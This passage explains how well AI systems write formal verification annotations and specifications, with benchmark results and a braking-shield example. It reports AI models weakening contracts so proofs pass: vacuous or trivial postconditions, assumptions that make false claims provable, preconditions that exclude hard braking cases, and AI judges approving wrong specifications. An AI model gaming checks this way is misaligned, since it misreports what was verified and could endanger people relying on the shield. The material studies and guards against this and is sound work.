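In 2025, annotations still looked like a serious barrier, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) proposed a tool that adds them with a language model. Researchers have since measured how well AI systems do this, but the scores depend on how much the AI has to write. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) distinguishes between benchmarks in which the AI only completes annotations, those in which it also writes the code, and those in which it writes the specification too.

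*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) covers the first two kinds. The first three rows below show its results, followed by those from *AutoACSL* and *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026).

| Task for the AI | What it received | Verifier | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add invariants and assertions | Code and contract | Dafny | 89.2% of 782 programs |
| Write code and proof | Contract | Dafny | 76.4% of 157 tasks |
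| Write code and proof | Contract | Verus | 30.7% of 157 tasks |
| Write all annotations | C code | Frama-C | 96% fully proved (604 programs) |
| Write the specification | Problem in English | Verus | 77.8% of 581 tasks |

The 2025 scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones in that study. Even with those older models, 96.8% of the Dafny annotation tasks were solved by at least one of the nine tested. Because the contract is fixed, a developer can try several models on the same program and keep any proof that passes.

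The 96% for C programs measures something different, because the AI had no statement of what each program was for and had to work out the contract from the code. The AI was prompted to write a postcondition for each path through the function, in the form "if this condition holds, the result is that". For a shield with the faulty 42 m rule, it would probably write a postcondition requiring the shield to pass commands at 42 m, and Frama-C would prove it.

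The AI also writes preconditions that exclude run-time errors. For the 32-bit shield, it might limit the speed to 45,000 mm/s, as the original contract did, even if nobody has decided that this limit is acceptable.

An AI could reach a perfect proof rate by writing contracts that require nothing of the code. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a Java function that switches a letter between upper and lower case. An AI wrote a postcondition that covered only lower-case letters and required only that the result be a capital letter, so a function that turned every "b" into "Q" would meet it. The verifier OpenJML accepted this contract, and it also accepted `ensures true`, which allows any result.

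Results for C also depend on how the AI gets its information. *AutoACSL* reports a full-proof rate 24.7% to 51.7% higher than with a code-only prompt, depending on the language model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) compared five ways of producing annotations and found rule-based methods more reliable than language models, especially for safety-related properties. For routine checks such as overflow, a developer can let Frama-C generate the obligations.

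Agarwal and colleagues tested how well models turn an English description into a precondition and a postcondition, which is the task closest to a shield designer's. They used problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with 57.8% and 51.1%. Companies have released stronger models since, so current scores are probably higher.

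The more lasting result is that writing a program and specifying it are different skills. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems that it had specified incorrectly. Some of the wrong specifications left out assumptions about the input, while others rejected correct answers or accepted incorrect ones. In a simplified example, the task is to find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A postcondition that only requires the chosen position to contain 20 would accept the fourth entry as well as the second.

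### Proofs of the wrong statement

Other trials have similarly found that a tool can accept a statement that doesn't express what was intended. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a verification company, collects several examples. In one study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, AI-written models of real distributed systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When asked to model one particular program, Claude essentially reproduced a published textbook-style specification of the general algorithm, which passed the checks but had little to do with that program.

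Even published proofs can prove the wrong statement. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files for OpenAI's mathematics papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed. No human has read the 17.4 million lines of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians know what the file should state because the hypothesis is short and more than 160 years old. A new shield has no established statement like this to check its specification against.

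An AI can also make a false requirement provable by changing the requirement's assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a deliberately wrong calculation, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the correct answer is 45. An AI translated it into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption can never be true and the false conclusion follows from it.

The same thing could happen with a shield and be harder to notice. Suppose a developer asks for a contract under which a car never hits an obstacle, whatever its speed and distance. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, cannot satisfy this contract because it needs 40 m to stop. To get a proof, the AI could add a precondition that the car always has enough room to stop, which looks reasonable but excludes the situations where the car needs to brake hardest.

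Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested AI-written annotations for another contract verifier. At least two researchers independently compared each contract before and after the AI worked on it, and recorded whether it had become weaker or stronger and whether the AI had changed the program's behaviour.

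A developer can prevent many of these changes by keeping the shield's contract in a protected file and rejecting any proof that alters it. The developer also has to reject proofs that add new axioms, but the AI can still add any loop invariant.

### Testing a specification

Protecting a contract is useful only if the contract is right, and one way to test that is to run it on examples. Agarwal and colleagues turned each specification into an ordinary Rust function and ran it on valid and invalid inputs and on correct and incorrect outputs. A good specification accepts the valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects the rest. They averaged about 230 tests per problem, many of which came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs with awkward inputs.

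GPT-5.3 Codex scored 58%, but it would have scored 77% if its specifications had been tested only on valid examples and not on cases they should reject. A developer who tests a shield's contract only on drives where the shield behaved correctly would similarly miss a contract that accepts behavior it should reject. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that passing every test doesn't prove a specification correct.

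Asking an AI to review the specification takes less effort but is less reliable. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) combined an AI judge with random tests. The judge missed seven wrong specifications and the tests caught two of them, leaving five wrong specifications out of 188.

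Random tests can miss a mistake in a braking rule. At 20 m/s, the faulty rule and the correct one disagree only for gaps between 42 and 42.814 m. A random gap between 0 and 200 m falls in this range about once in 250 tests, so 100 tests would miss the mistake about two times in three. Tests with gaps close to the limit are much more likely to catch it.

The expected answers should come from simulating the car, not from the rule itself. At a gap of 42.5 m, for example, a simulation would show that a car that accelerates for one more period can no longer stop in time. The correct output is therefore full braking, which a contract with the 42 m rule would reject.

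Another method is to alter the program and check whether the contract rejects the altered versions. In *Spec-Harness*, an exact contract for the letter function scored 0.94 by this method, the AI's weak contract 0.36 and the empty one 0.09. The empty contract should have scored zero, but OpenJML couldn't prove a range check in one altered program, a failure unrelated to the contract. The score also doesn't show which clause needs repair.

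A high score can also be misleading because it measures how precisely the contract describes the program, not whether the program is safe. If the shield's code and contract both contain the 42 m rule, almost any change to the code would violate the contract, including one that corrected the rule.

A developer could also ask a second AI to translate the contract back into English. The translation might reveal a missing "not" or mixed-up units, but English versions did not significantly improve people's judgement in the capture-the-flag experiment. Agarwal and colleagues mention a related method in which an AI reconstructs the code from the specification. If a shield's contract contained only the safety requirement, the AI might return a program that always brakes, which would make the omission obvious.

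Comparing independently written versions is more promising for a short formula. One person or AI might write the faulty rule, v² + 1000v ≤ 10,000d, and another the correct one, v² + 1400v + 140,000 ≤ 10,000d. An SMT solver can look for a speed and a gap that satisfy only one of them, such as 20,000 mm/s and 42,500 mm. But if the same AI writes both versions from the same English sentence, both may leave out the acceleration.

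A disagreement also doesn't show which version is wrong. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* found problems in the benchmark's human-written reference specifications in 16 of 188 cases, and five genuine errors by the AI.

### AI help for people without training

AI helps beginners finish verification tasks more than it helps them judge the results. In the Dafny experiment, students with ChatGPT scored much higher overall but did worse on specifications than on code. Today's models would probably do much better on both. But students would still have to decide whether the contract matched the description, and the programmers who judged AI-generated postconditions did this poorly and overconfidently.

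Letting an AI change the contract until the proof succeeds also creates a new danger for beginners. They lose the warning of a stuck proof, and may be less able than a specialist to notice how the contract has changed.

### Dividing the work on the braking shield

The shield's 23 lines of annotations fall into three groups when an AI writes them.

| Annotations | Lines | What exposes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
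| Contract of `min_gap` and its loop annotations | 10 | A failed proof in `min_gap` or `shield` |
| The shield's clauses on array length, memory, separation and frame | 5 | A failed proof in the calling program, if someone verifies it |
| Braking rule, input ranges and required response | 8 | Tests, a simulation or a proof about the car |

A developer can leave the first ten lines entirely to the AI, including the postconditions of `min_gap`. If a postcondition is false, the proof of `min_gap` fails. If it is too weak, the proof of `shield` fails, because that proof relies on it. The AI can also draft the next five lines, but somebody has to check that the calling program meets the preconditions.

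An AI can help with the last eight lines too. If an engineer supplies the safe set and the plant model, the AI can derive the braking rule, write the lemmas that connect it to the car's motion and try to prove them. An attempt to prove the 42 m rule would then fail. This would spare the engineer much of the algebra and some of the control theory that make shields hard to verify.

The proof depends on decisions that the engineer still has to make. Tolmach and Klaus list similar decisions for a queue shared by several parts of a program, such as whether memory allocation can fail. For the car, somebody has to decide whether the shield must work on ice or the car should stay off icy roads, what an empty list of obstacles means, and how large a sensor error to allow for. Allowing for 3 m instead of 2 m covers larger, rarer errors but makes the shield brake unnecessarily more often. The right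 allowance depends on measurements of the sensor and on how much risk the people responsible for the car will accept.

An AI may fill in a missing number without asking. Suppose nobody specifies the braking rate, and the AI chooses 7 m/s², a plausible figure for a dry road. At 20 m/s the shield would then require a gap of 31.2 m instead of 42.8 m, and every proof about the code and the model would still succeed. If the car brakes at only 5 m/s², it could hit the obstacle at about 10.8 m/s, or 39 km/h.
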